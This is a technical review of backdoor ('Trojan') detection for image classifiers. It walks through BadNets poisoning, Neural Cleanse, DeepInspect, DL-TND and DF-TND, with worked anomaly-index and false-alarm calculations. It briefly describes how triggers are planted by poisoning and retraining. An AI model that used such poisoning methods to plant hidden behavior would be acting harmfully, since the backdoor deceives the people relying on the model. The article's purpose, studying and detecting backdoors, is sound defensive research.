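# Black-box and data-free trigger inversion for detecting backdoored image classifiers

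## How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger, and what access it needs

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of traffic sign. A backdoor, which many papers call a "Trojan", is behavior that an attacker has planted in such a model. The model classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but whenever a picture carries a certain trigger, the model outputs the target class, which the attacker chose in advance. The trigger may be a small patch, a faint pattern over the whole image or a slight warping of it.

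Trigger inversion detects backdoored models before anyone relies on them. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they search for a change to the input that makes the model assign most images to a single class. If a suspiciously small change is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Most later work builds on or challenges Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that needs the model's weights and clean data, meaning correctly classified images without triggers. Many people who want to inspect a model lack one or both. Black-box methods don't need the weights, and data-free methods don't need clean images from the model's own task.

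### A backdoor in a traffic-sign model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that planting a backdoor takes little more than mislabeled pictures. They used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three broad classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom to the training set and labeled them "speed limit". Then they trained a standard network on the mixture.

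The resulting model averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for a model trained without the poisoned pictures. The poisoned model classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

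A customer who tests this model on held-out pictures sees an accuracy drop of 0.7 percentage points, which is too small to cause alarm. Accuracy tests cannot expose the backdoor unless the test pictures contain yellow squares, so the defender has to search for the square.

### The search

Pasting a trigger onto a picture has a simple formula:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the stamped one, and the pattern p holds the new colors. The mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of its color in x′ that comes from the pattern. At 0.2, the result is one-fifth pattern and four-fifths original picture. For the yellow square, m is 1 inside the square, where the pattern covers the picture completely, and 0 everywhere else, where the picture is unchanged.

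An attacker picks m and p and computes x′. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, ran the formula the other way, treating m and p as unknowns. For a candidate class c, they look for the mask and pattern that

minimize Σ over x in X of [ ℓ(c, f(x′)) + λ · |m| ]

X is the set of clean images, and f(x′) is the model's output, a probability for every class. The cross-entropy ℓ is here minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class c. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values over all pixels. If every mask value is 0 or 1, this is the number of pixels changed.

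The weight λ controls how strongly the search penalizes a larger mask. If λ is too high, the search returns a tiny stamp that fools the model only occasionally. If it is too low, the search returns a large stamp that always works but gives the defender no information. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the run so that the stamp makes the model classify more than 99% of the images as c.

Neural Cleanse solves the problem with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. It runs a separate search for each class, so a model with 43 classes needs 43 searches. For a face-recognition model covering 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, and the whole inspection took 5.2 hours on one graphics card of the period. Stopping all the searches early, then finishing only the promising ones and a random sample for comparison, cut the total to 1.3 hours.

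### Why a small mask is suspicious

In a clean model, a single stamp that makes the model classify every stop sign and every warning sign as a speed limit has to override a lot of varied content, so it has to be large. In a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger already does this, so the smallest mask for the target class should be no larger than the trigger. Attackers keep triggers small so that people won't notice them. When Wang and colleagues backdoored a model for German traffic signs with a white square of 4×4 pixels (norm 16), their search found a mask of norm 14.71 in the same place.

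The argument holds only if the trigger is small compared with the changes needed to make the model assign images to a clean class. In the German traffic-sign model, which takes 32×32-pixel images, the target class no longer stood out once the square trigger was larger than 14×14 pixels. Most classes must also be clean to provide a normal baseline for comparison. When more than 8 of the 43 classes were infected, the comparison failed, although the search still recovered the triggers.

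A small trigger guarantees a small mask, but a small mask doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger. It can also appear without an attacker, for instance because the model has a weak spot. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) counts any trigger with a high attack success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. That is sensible for deciding whether to deploy a model, but less helpful for deciding whether to accuse the supplier.

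### The anomaly index, worked on a clean model

After the last search, the defender has one mask size per class and must decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values don't distort much. The MAD is the median of the distances between each class's mask size and the median mask size. If the mask sizes are normally distributed, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this scaled MAD. Neural Cleanse marks a class as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

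In the 2019 Neural Cleanse tests, the anomaly index separated backdoored models from clean ones, with all six backdoored models above 3 and all their clean counterparts below 2. But in two of the backdoored face-recognition models, the rule also flagged classes that nobody had attacked, including 23 in the model that recognizes 1,283 people.

Neural Cleanse does not always work so well. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists the ten mask sizes that Neural Cleanse found in a clean model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The distances and indices below are calculated from those sizes.

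| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 37.78 | 20.48 | 30.10 | 36.31 | 34.90 | 34.67 | 37.78 | 44.82 | 38.19 | 31.11 |
| Distance from median | 2.2 | 15.1 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Anomaly index | 0.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

With ten values, the median falls halfway between the fifth and sixth, 34.90 and 36.31, which gives 35.605. The middle two distances from the median are 2.175 and 2.585, so the MAD is 2.38 and the scaled MAD is about 3.53. Class 1 lies 15.125 below the median, so its anomaly index is 15.125 / 3.53, or about 4.3. Class 7's index also exceeds the threshold of 2, but the rule doesn't flag it because its mask is unusually large rather than small. The rule would have flagged any mask smaller than about 28.5. Neural Cleanse therefore reports a backdoor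 into class 1 of a model that has none, with an index well above the threshold.

In absolute terms, 20.48 is much larger than the mask sizes Neural Cleanse found for real triggers. When Dong and colleagues planted triggers of one, four and nine pixels in CIFAR-10 models, the masks it found for the target class averaged between 0.6 and 2.3. But the index measures only relative size. Most of the other masks here are close in size, so the scaled MAD is small and a moderate dip becomes an extreme outlier. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the assumption of a normal distribution, which holds poorly when there are few classes. The search also contributes, because Neural Cleanse allows fractional mask values, so a faint stamp over a large area can have a low norm.

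### Where the gradients and the images come in

Gradient descent has to know how the objective changes when each entry of m and p changes a little. Write g for the derivative of ℓ with respect to the stamped image x′. For a single picture, the chain rule gives

slope with respect to p: m · g

slope with respect to m: (p − x) · g + λ

where the product in the second line also adds up over the three color channels. The defender already has m, p, x and λ. Only g is missing. Computing it exactly means carrying derivatives backward through every layer of the network, and that takes the weights. So the demand for white-box access comes down to this one quantity, which the search needs afresh for every image at every step.

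If the defender can only submit images and read the output probabilities, they can still compute the loss ℓ, because it depends only on the probability of class c. They can therefore score any proposed mask and pattern, but they get no gradient to show how to improve them. If the model returns only the top class, the defender can't compute ℓ and can only count how many images are classified as c. This count gives little guidance because, as Popovic and colleagues point out, a small improvement to a trigger is unlikely to change the label of any example, so the ASR usually stays the same.

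The objective uses the pixels of the clean images X but not their true labels, so unlabeled images can sometimes work. The images need to resemble the inputs an attacker's trigger has to override, and they need to cover the classes. If the model already puts nearly all of X in class c, the search will return an almost empty mask for that class whether or not the model has a backdoor. Dong and colleagues warn of this problem with artificial images.

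Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on full training sets (35,288 images for the German traffic signs). They repeated the detection with half of the test images (6,315 for the traffic signs) and again got anomaly indices above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. Neural Cleanse therefore does not need the training set, but thousands of images is still more than many defenders have.

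### Two separate scales

Weights and images can go missing independently, so it helps to keep two scales apart.

Model access has three levels. White-box access means having the weights, and so the gradients. Score access means sending the model inputs and getting back a probability for every class. Label-only access means getting back only the predicted class. A query is one input together with the model's answer.

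The defender may have many clean images, a few, or only one. With less access, the defender has only substitutes, either photographs of unrelated things or synthetic inputs that the defender generates. In the most restrictive case, the defender has no images.

A company that sends its own images to a contractor for training has the most access, because it gets the model's weights back and still has the images. People who download a model from a public collection also have the weights but may have no images. For them, *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents two detectors: DL-TND, which uses one clean image per class, and DF-TND, which can start from random noise. *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is intended for the maintainer of a model-sharing platform, who stores other people's models and has no clean samples for them.

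An outside auditor can be in a similar position. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a security firm that vets models adapted from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The firm receives the weights but none of the client's images, and works with about 1,000 unlabeled pictures of other things.

Buyers of a commercial service have less access to the model. Dong and colleagues give the example of hospitals, banks and governments that use a vendor's model through an API, an interface for sending queries, while the vendor keeps the weights as intellectual property. They expect a third-party inspector to face the same restriction, for privacy reasons. Their method B3D uses clean images, and a variant, B3D-SS, uses synthetic ones. In Popovic and colleagues' threat model, the developer gets an API or a sealed executable, plus a few clean samples. The attacker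 supplies those samples, which is a slight concern.

*AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) describes defenders who have label-only access to models inside embedded devices and remote cloud services, but who can supply 40 clean images per class. Someone using a phone app can take plenty of pictures but has almost no access to the model, whereas the platform maintainer has ample access but few pictures.

In *DeepInspect* (2019), Chen, Fu and colleagues called their detector black-box and wrote that it needs only API access. The detector reconstructs images from the model, then trains a trigger generator with the inspected model in the loop. Guo and colleagues object that this training requires the model's parameters, and Dong and colleagues also class the detector as white-box, so the table lists it as white-box.

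Two more white-box methods reduce the need for clean data. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) presents SmoothInv, which recovers patch triggers from one clean image. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (2022) presents FRED, which generates synthetic images to replace clean data. FRED removes backdoors rather than detecting them, but it addresses the same shortage of images.

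| Model access | Many clean images | A few | One | Unrelated or synthetic | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Neural Cleanse | DL-TND | SmoothInv | DeepInspect, FRED, CLIP-Inspector | DF-TND |
| Score | B3D | DeBackdoor | – | B3D-SS | – |
| Label-only | – | AEVA | – | – | – |

The line between "many" and "a few" images is approximate. B3D used 10,000 clean images on CIFAR-10 but only 500 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, or 50 per class, which is only slightly more than AEVA's 40. The gaps in the bottom row are more important, because they mean that none of these methods works from labels alone without real images of the model's own classes.

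## DeepInspect: reconstructed training images and a trigger generator

Suppliers rarely ship training data with a model, partly because it often contains personal information. DeepInspect, by Chen and colleagues, therefore uses reconstructed images in place of clean ones. It also uses a single network to produce triggers for all classes, rather than running a separate search for each.

### Reconstructing images from the model

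The images come from model inversion, which means reconstructing inputs typical of a class from the model itself. It's easy to confuse with trigger inversion, which looks for one change that works on many different inputs. For each class t, the defender looks for an image x that minimizes

c(x) = 1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x)

Here f(x; t) is the probability that the model gives to class t, so 1 − f(x; t) falls toward 0 as that probability rises toward 1. AuxInfo is an optional penalty for images that conflict with other things the defender knows about real inputs. The defender computes the slope of c with respect to each pixel, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers c, and repeats. Chen and colleagues made five images per class this way in their timing tests.

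This procedure began as an attack on privacy. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used it to recover a person's face from a face-recognition model, given only the person's name. They trained three small models on photographs of 40 people, and the deepest had two hidden layers. People who saw a reconstruction from the simplest model, which had no hidden layers, could usually pick the right person out of a lineup. The other two models gave faint or blurry faces. DeepInspect applies the same idea to much deeper networks.

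Whether the reconstructed images look like the training data matters less to a defender than to someone trying to recover private data. The defender only needs images that the model confidently assigns to their intended classes, so that a trigger has a prediction to override. But a reconstructed stop sign may not resist a trigger as strongly as a photographed one, because gradient descent can produce any image that the model scores highly, including one that looks like noise to a person.

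### Training the trigger generator

DeepInspect borrows its layout from the generative adversarial network (GAN). In an ordinary GAN, a generator produces fake images, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the two networks improve by competing. In DeepInspect, the inspected model takes the discriminator's place and never changes. The generator G receives some random numbers z and a class t, and outputs a trigger G(z, t) with the same dimensions as the image. Writing D for the inspected model, the goal is

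D(x + G(z, t)) = t

for the reconstructed images x. Because G depends on z, it can produce many different triggers for the same class.

DeepInspect adds its trigger to the picture, whereas Neural Cleanse uses a mask to blend a pattern into it. Adding enough brightness turns a square white in any picture, if the program clips the result to the valid color range. But no fixed addition turns a square the same gray in every picture, so the generator can only approximate a gray sticker.

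Three losses guide the training:

- Misclassification loss: L_trigger = −log of the probability that D gives to class t for x + G(z, t)
- Adversarial loss: L_GAN = (D_prob(x + G(z, t)) − 1)²
- Size penalty: L_pert = max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − thres)

Each is an average over the reconstructed images, and the generator minimizes L_trigger + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · L_pert.

The misclassification loss serves the same purpose as the cross-entropy in Neural Cleanse. The adversarial loss is supposed to make stamped images indistinguishable from unstamped ones, but it's hard to see how it could. An image classifier only has outputs for its classes, without the "real or fake" output of a normal discriminator. Chen and colleagues also don't define D_prob. If D_prob is the probability of class t, the adversarial loss repeats the misclassification loss and does nothing more to make stamped images realistic.

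The size penalty is a hinge loss on the trigger's L1 norm, which here is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. It equals the amount by which the norm exceeds a threshold that the defender picks. With a threshold of 20, a trigger of norm 50 has a penalty of 30, while triggers of norm 20 and norm 5 have none. The penalty therefore stops pushing the generator toward smaller triggers once the norm reaches the threshold.

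The weights γ₁ and γ₂ balance the losses. Chen and colleagues choose them so that the generated triggers reach an ASR of at least 95%, slightly below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires.

### Why one generator scales better

Neural Cleanse runs a new search from scratch for every class, so its run time is roughly the time for one search multiplied by the number of classes. DeepInspect trains a single generator for all classes, drawing a class t at random during training. What the generator learns about changing the model's output for one class can help with the others. Training still has to sample every class often enough, and model inversion still has to produce images for each one, so run time grows with the number of classes, but it should grow more slowly than Neural Cleanse's.

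Large images cause a separate difficulty because the generator needs more layers to output all their values. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values, and Chen and colleagues found a generator of that size too computationally demanding and unstable to train. For models that take large images, they first train an auto-encoder on the reconstructed images. It consists of an encoder network that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network that expands the code back into an image. They then place the trained decoder between the generator and the inspected model, so the generator only has to output a code. This limits the generator to triggers that the decoder can output, and the decoder was trained only on reconstructed images.

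Neural Cleanse can't use this shortcut, according to Chen and colleagues, because it recovers a two-dimensional mask and a three-dimensional pattern separately.

### The test for an unusually small trigger

After training, the defender has a trigger size for every class and tests these sizes for an outlier, as in Neural Cleanse. DeepInspect changes the anomaly index in two ways.

DeepInspect measures spread only among the classes below the median, because only small triggers are suspicious. This is a variant of the double MAD, which computes one deviation for values below the median and another for values above it. *Double MAD*, a guide by Real Statistics, recommends the full version for skewed data. The scaling and the cutoff of 2 stay the same.

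The clean CIFAR-10 model in which Neural Cleanse falsely reported a backdoor shows the effect. Five of its ten mask sizes lie below the median, at distances of 0.705, 0.935, 4.495, 5.505 and 15.125. Their median is 4.495, which gives a scaled MAD of 6.66. The index of class 1 is then 15.125 / 6.66, or about 2.3, instead of 4.3, so the test still raises a false alarm, but only narrowly.

The other change is less helpful. DeepInspect compares the triggers' size penalties, which can't fall below zero, instead of their norms. A class's index therefore can't exceed the median penalty divided by the scaled MAD. Suppose the threshold is 20, the median norm is 50 and the scaled MAD is 20. A test on norms would flag a trigger of norm 5, which is 45 below the median and so has an index of 2.25. But the trigger's penalty is zero, only 30 below the median penalty, so DeepInspect gives it an index of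 1.5 and doesn't flag it. The choice of threshold can thus determine whether the test can flag any class.

### Results on five backdoored models

Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They used the BadNets method to plant a white-square trigger in the models for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for German traffic signs. For the larger models they used TrojanNN, which attacks a model that is already trained. The attacker tunes the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons, reconstructs training data from the model, and partly retrains the model on a mixture of that data and images stamped with the trigger. Both TrojanNN and DeepInspect therefore relied on reconstructed images.

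| Model | Classes | Trigger | ASR | Anomaly index | ASR after patching | Index after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 4×4 pixels | 100.0% | 3.59 | 7.4% | 1.56 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 4×4 pixels | 98.9% | 3.15 | 8.8% | 1.42 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 40×40 pixels | 98.3% | 3.82 | 9.4% | 1.67 |
| VGGFace, square | 2,622 | 7% of the image | 99.9% | 6.91 | 9.7% | 1.79 |
| VGGFace, watermark | 2,622 | 7% of the image | 97.4% | 6.68 | 8.9% | 1.82 |

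All five backdoored models scored above the cutoff of 2 and all the clean ones scored below it, so Chen and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. They ran each experiment ten times and published the averages, so individual runs could still have misclassified a model. Five backdoored models are also too few to establish a low error rate.

They then compared DeepInspect with Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models with square triggers of different sizes. For a fair comparison, they ran Neural Cleanse on the same kind of reconstructed images. Neural Cleanse missed the 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixel triggers, while DeepInspect detected every size they tried.

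With real images, Neural Cleanse had failed to identify the target class only for squares larger than 14×14, so the miss at 16×16 was expected. The other two misses are more informative. A 2×2 trigger should be the easiest to spot because it leaves such a small mask. The models differed between the two papers, but the reconstructed images are probably the cause. The comparison therefore shows only that DeepInspect works better than Neural Cleanse with poor images. Chen and colleagues say that the two perform about equally well with clean data.

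In a harder test on MNIST, the attacker used one trigger for several target classes and labeled each stamped training image with one of those classes at random. DeepInspect detected the backdoors with three and five target classes but missed the one with seven, while Neural Cleanse missed all three backdoors. When seven of the ten classes are infected, the median class is probably infected too, so the outlier test has no clean baseline.

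DeepInspect also handles only attacks that send images from all classes to one or more target classes. Chen and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows the defense could choose a source class and a target class so that the trigger isn't noticeably smaller than the changes other classes need, though they expect this to make the backdoor less effective.

### Run time against Neural Cleanse

On the same graphics card, Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster than DeepInspect on the model with 10 classes and 1.2 times faster on the one with 43, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster with 2,622. Both methods' times include model inversion, and DeepInspect's also include training the auto-encoder when it used one.

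The trend supports the case for a shared generator but doesn't isolate the generator's effect. DeepInspect also used an auto-encoder for the models with 1,000 or more classes, so part of the gain may come from the shorter codes. Stopping searches early made Neural Cleanse about four times faster on a large face-recognition model. If Chen and colleagues didn't use early stopping in their comparison, using it would remove much of DeepInspect's speed advantage.

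DeepInspect is faster than Neural Cleanse but can still be slow. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the DeepInspect paper, names as DeepInspect's drawback that its run time "increases significantly for large models".

### Patching a model without clean data

The trained generator can also help repair a backdoored model. The defender stamps generated triggers for the detected target class onto 15% of the reconstructed images and keeps their original labels. The defender then trains the model for ten more rounds on these and the other reconstructed images, so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

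Patching reduced the ASR from 97–100% to between 7.4% and 9.7%. Accuracy on ordinary test images changed by at most one percentage point and rose for three of the five models. All five patched models also passed DeepInspect's own test, but this is weak evidence of a full repair because the trigger still worked on up to one image in ten.

Chen and colleagues report that patching with clean data can lower the ASR to about 3%. Patching with reconstructed images achieves most of that reduction but leaves the ASR 4 to 7 percentage points higher, which is a rare direct measure of the effect of lacking clean images. The 3% is a single approximate figure without a breakdown by model, so the gap for any one model is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect on detection, which doesn't require retraining the model.

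### How often a cutoff of 2 should raise a false alarm

Chen and colleagues state that a cutoff of 2 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, assuming that the trigger sizes follow a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, counting both tails. DeepInspect tests only the left tail, which holds about 2.3%. A one-sided test at 5% would have a cutoff of 1.645.

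For a single class, this makes the test stricter than advertised. But the defender applies it to every class and distrusts the whole model if even one class fails. In a clean model with 43 classes, the expected number of false flags is 43 × 0.0228, or about one. If the classes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)⁴³ ≈ 63%

So under the paper's assumption, DeepInspect should reject nearly two in three clean traffic-sign models. If the false-positive rate were actually 5% per class, it would reject 89% of them.

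The same calculation gives the cutoff that would keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for a whole clean model:

| Classes | Chance of a false alarm at cutoff 2 | Cutoff for a 5% chance | Index of the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 | 3.59 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 | 3.15 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| 2,622 | nearly 100% | 4.11 | 6.91 and 6.68 |

With these cutoffs, DeepInspect would narrowly miss the backdoor in the 1,000-class model and barely catch the one in the traffic-sign model. It would catch backdoors by a comfortable margin only in the face-recognition models.

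The experiments contradict the assumption, however. If the sizes were normal and independent, a clean model with 1,000 classes would have about a one in ten billion chance of passing at cutoff 2, and its smallest trigger would typically lie about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. The clean model passed, so the trigger sizes must either have a much shorter left tail than a normal distribution or depend strongly on one another.

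Both are plausible, because the size penalty can't go below zero and all the triggers come from one generator. Neural Cleanse has neither feature, and its 23 false flags among 1,283 faces are close to the 29 that the normal assumption predicts. DeepInspect's low false-alarm rate may well be real, but the significance level doesn't explain it. To know the false-alarm rate, a defender would have to measure it on many clean models of the same kind.

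### A less favorable independent test

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, a common platform for backdoor attacks and defenses, and used it to test their own version of DeepInspect against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten backdoored models for each. DeepInspect's average anomaly index for the target class was at most 0.76, well below the cutoff of 2. Neural Cleanse exceeded the cutoff on six of the eight attacks.

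DeepInspect also recovered the triggers less accurately than Neural Cleanse. For BadNets, Pang and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the area that the planted and recovered triggers share by the total area they cover. DeepInspect scored 0.25 and Neural Cleanse scored 0.55. DeepInspect was faster, taking 410 seconds per model compared with 1,800 for Neural Cleanse.

This is a poor result, but Pang and colleagues didn't follow the 2019 recipe exactly. In their settings, DeepInspect gets a 10% sample of the real dataset instead of reconstructed images, which should have made its task easier. They also list 20 rounds of training "per label", which suggests that the generator handled one class at a time. In the documentation of the software, TrojanVision's *model_inspection*, the adversarial loss has a default weight of zero and the size penalty has a fixed weight of 0.02. Chen and colleagues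 instead adjusted the weights until the triggers reached an ASR of 95%.

If D_prob is just the probability of class t, leaving out the adversarial loss shouldn't matter much. A fixed weight on the size penalty could matter a lot, because it may produce triggers that are small but don't work, and then their sizes can't be compared. The test suggests that the original results depend on careful tuning, though it doesn't refute them. It also casts doubt on the claim that DeepInspect matches Neural Cleanse when real data is available.

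### Why the "black-box" label is wrong

Chen and colleagues list the need for white-box access among the flaws of Neural Cleanse that DeepInspect removes. They assume that the defender knows only the image dimensions, the number of classes and the model's probabilities for any input. They argue that recovering triggers "does not need any information about model internals".

This is true of the losses, which depend only on the model's outputs. DeepInspect doesn't look at individual neurons either, as some detectors do. But the defender also has to minimize those losses, and that takes gradients. By the chain rule, the slope of the misclassification loss with respect to a generator weight w is

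(∂G/∂w) · g

summed over all the pixel values. The defender built the generator and can compute ∂G/∂w. But g is the same derivative with respect to the stamped image that Neural Cleanse needs, and computing it exactly takes the model's weights, hence the objection by Guo and colleagues. Dong and colleagues add that "black-box" in the DeepInspect paper really means that the defender has no clean data.

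Model inversion has the same problem because it also uses gradient descent. In principle, a defender can estimate the gradient from probabilities alone by changing one pixel value slightly at a time and measuring how the probabilities change. Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on their face-recognition models. For the model without hidden layers, it took about a minute, and the faces looked identical to those obtained with exact gradients.

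The other models were far harder. An image had about 10,300 pixels, and each gradient took about two queries per pixel. At 70 milliseconds per query, one step took about 24 minutes, and reconstruction needed thousands of steps. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that reconstructing a single face would take 50 to 80 days.

A 32×32 color traffic sign has only 3,072 values, but estimating one gradient on one image still takes about 6,100 queries. With five reconstructed images for each of 43 classes, one pass over the data would take 1.3 million queries, and training a generator takes many passes. Rounding the probabilities is another obstacle, since the attack no longer produced a recognizable face when Fredrikson and colleagues rounded them to the nearest 0.05. Better gradient estimates need fewer queries, and B3D uses one to make both its synthetic inputs and its triggers. Chen and colleagues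 describe no such estimate, so DeepInspect as published is a white-box method that needs no clean data.

*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) still describes DeepInspect as a detector for black-box models, as did Zhang and colleagues in 2022. Their own detector is closer to being black-box. It tries triggers of different positions, shapes, colors, sizes and rotations, without using a generator, and checks whether the model's predictions lean toward one class. However, it needs clean example images to stamp the triggers on, which DeepInspect was designed to do without.

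## DF-TND: inspecting a model with random noise images

DeepInspect has to reconstruct images of every class before it can search for triggers. In 2020, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse) reported in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* that their detector DF-TND can work with random noise images instead. Its companion, DL-TND, needs at least one clean image per class.

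Both detectors use the network's penultimate layer, just before the part that computes the class scores, and neither judges a class by the size of its trigger. Each neuron in this layer outputs a number, its activation, which shows how strongly it responds to the picture. In the paper's notation, r(x) is the list of all d activations for a picture x, r_i(x) is the i-th activation, and f_k(x) is the logit of class k, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability.

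An API doesn't return these activations, so both detectors need the weights, and estimating gradients from class probabilities wouldn't help.

### DL-TND: a shared change compared with individual ones

Both detectors stamp pictures in the same way as Neural Cleanse. The paper writes δ for the pattern and x̂(m, δ) for the stamped picture. For each class k, DL-TND searches for a universal perturbation u(k), which is one mask and pattern shared by all the images:

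minimize ℓ_atk(x̂(m, δ); D_k−) + ℓ̄_atk(x̂(m, δ); D_k) + λ‖m‖₁

D_k contains the images that the model assigns to class k, and D_k− contains the rest. The loss ℓ_atk falls when the stamp changes the predictions for images in D_k−, and the loss ℓ̄_atk falls when the predictions for images in D_k stay the same. The objective doesn't require the changed predictions to be class k. But if k is the target class of a backdoor, the attacker's trigger keeps both losses low, since it changes the prediction for every image in D_k− to k and leaves the predictions for D_k unchanged.

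DL-TND then takes each image x_i outside class k and searches for a perturbation s(k, i) that sends this one image to k. It compares the two perturbations by their effect on the penultimate layer:

v_i(k) = cos( r(x̂_i(u(k))), r(x̂_i(s(k, i))) )

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of activations are proportional to each other and 0 if they are unrelated.

In a clean model, the easiest way to get a ship classified as a cat probably differs from the easiest way to get a frog classified as one, and neither has much in common with a shared perturbation that only has to disrupt predictions. A backdoored model has a shortcut to the target class that works from any picture, so even a search on a single picture is likely to find it. The shared and individual perturbations then activate the same neurons. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their measurements fit it. The similarity scores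 for the target class cluster near 1, while those for other classes and for clean models spread out around 0.

For each class, the detector takes a percentile of the scores, such as the median, as the detection index I(k). It flags the class if I(k) reaches or exceeds a threshold T₁. The index doesn't depend on mask size, so the detector should be less likely than Neural Cleanse to miss a backdoor with a large trigger.

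The individual searches take a lot of computation when there are many classes. With two images for each of 43 traffic signs, DL-TND needs 43 shared searches and 43 × 84 = 3,612 individual ones.

Wang and colleagues tested DL-TND on 85 backdoored and 85 clean models. These were ResNet-50, VGG16 and AlexNet models trained on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs or a nine-class subset of ImageNet. With a threshold of 0.7, DL-TND correctly classified 82 of the backdoored models and 84 of the clean ones, compared with 48 and 54 for Neural Cleanse. These tests used five images per class, or two for the traffic signs, rather than one.

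### DF-TND: exciting neurons from noise

DF-TND starts from a seed image x, which can be a photograph or random noise. It looks for a small change to the image that makes the penultimate layer respond as strongly as possible:

maximize over m, δ, w: Σ from i = 1 to d of [ w_i r_i(x̂(m, δ)) ] − λ‖m‖₁

subject to {δ, m} ∈ C, 0 ≤ w ≤ 1, 1ᵀw = 1

The set C restricts pattern values to between 0 and 255 and mask values to 0 or 1, though the solver also allows mask values in between. The weights w determine how much each neuron counts, and the last condition makes them add up to 1. With equal weights, the search would maximize the average activation. But a backdoor tends to cause unusually high activations in only a few neurons, so Wang and colleagues optimize the weights too.

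The sum is linear in w, so for any image it is largest when all the weight is on the most active neuron. The search therefore favors the neuron that a small change can excite most, and the defender doesn't have to test the neurons one by one.

The solver runs for 5,000 rounds. In each round, it moves the mask values along the gradient, reduces them by a fixed amount and sets any that are too small to zero, which keeps the mask sparse. The solver then updates the pattern and the weights.

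The objective doesn't include a specific class, so one search per seed image covers all classes, whereas Neural Cleanse needs a search for each class. When Fu and colleagues timed both methods on four kinds of models, DF-TND took 13 to 106 seconds per model, and Neural Cleanse took 32 minutes to 10 hours.

Classes come in only after the search. The defender repeats it for N seed images and calculates how much the logit of each class has risen on average:

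L_k = (1/N) Σ from i = 1 to N of [ f_k(x̂_i(p(i))) − f_k(x_i) ]

Here p(i) = (m(i), δ(i)) is the mask and pattern found for seed image x_i. If L_k is at least a threshold T₂, DF-TND reports a backdoor with target class k.

In an example from the appendix, Wang and colleagues ran ten seed images on a backdoored model and a clean one. The target class's logit rose by at least 600 in the backdoored model, while no logit rose by more than 10 in the clean one. Comparing probabilities instead of logits would obscure most of this difference. If the other logits stay the same, a rise of 10 already multiplies a class's odds by about 22,000, so both models could be almost certain.

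The appendix also describes a refinement in which the defender finds the strongest neuron and then maximizes only that neuron. In one example, this increased the largest rise in the target logit from 600 to 2,500, so the original search evidently hadn't focused entirely on that neuron.

### Why noise can stand in for photographs

In the usual attack, the poisoned training images have varied backgrounds but the same trigger and label, so the model learns to respond to the trigger whatever surrounds it. If the background doesn't matter, noise should work as well as a photograph behind the trigger.

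This argument doesn't apply to Neural Cleanse in the same way. Neural Cleanse measures how small a change can override the content of real pictures, and noise has little content to override, so the masks for clean classes could shrink too. DF-TND measures how strongly the model responds, which doesn't require the picture to have content to override.

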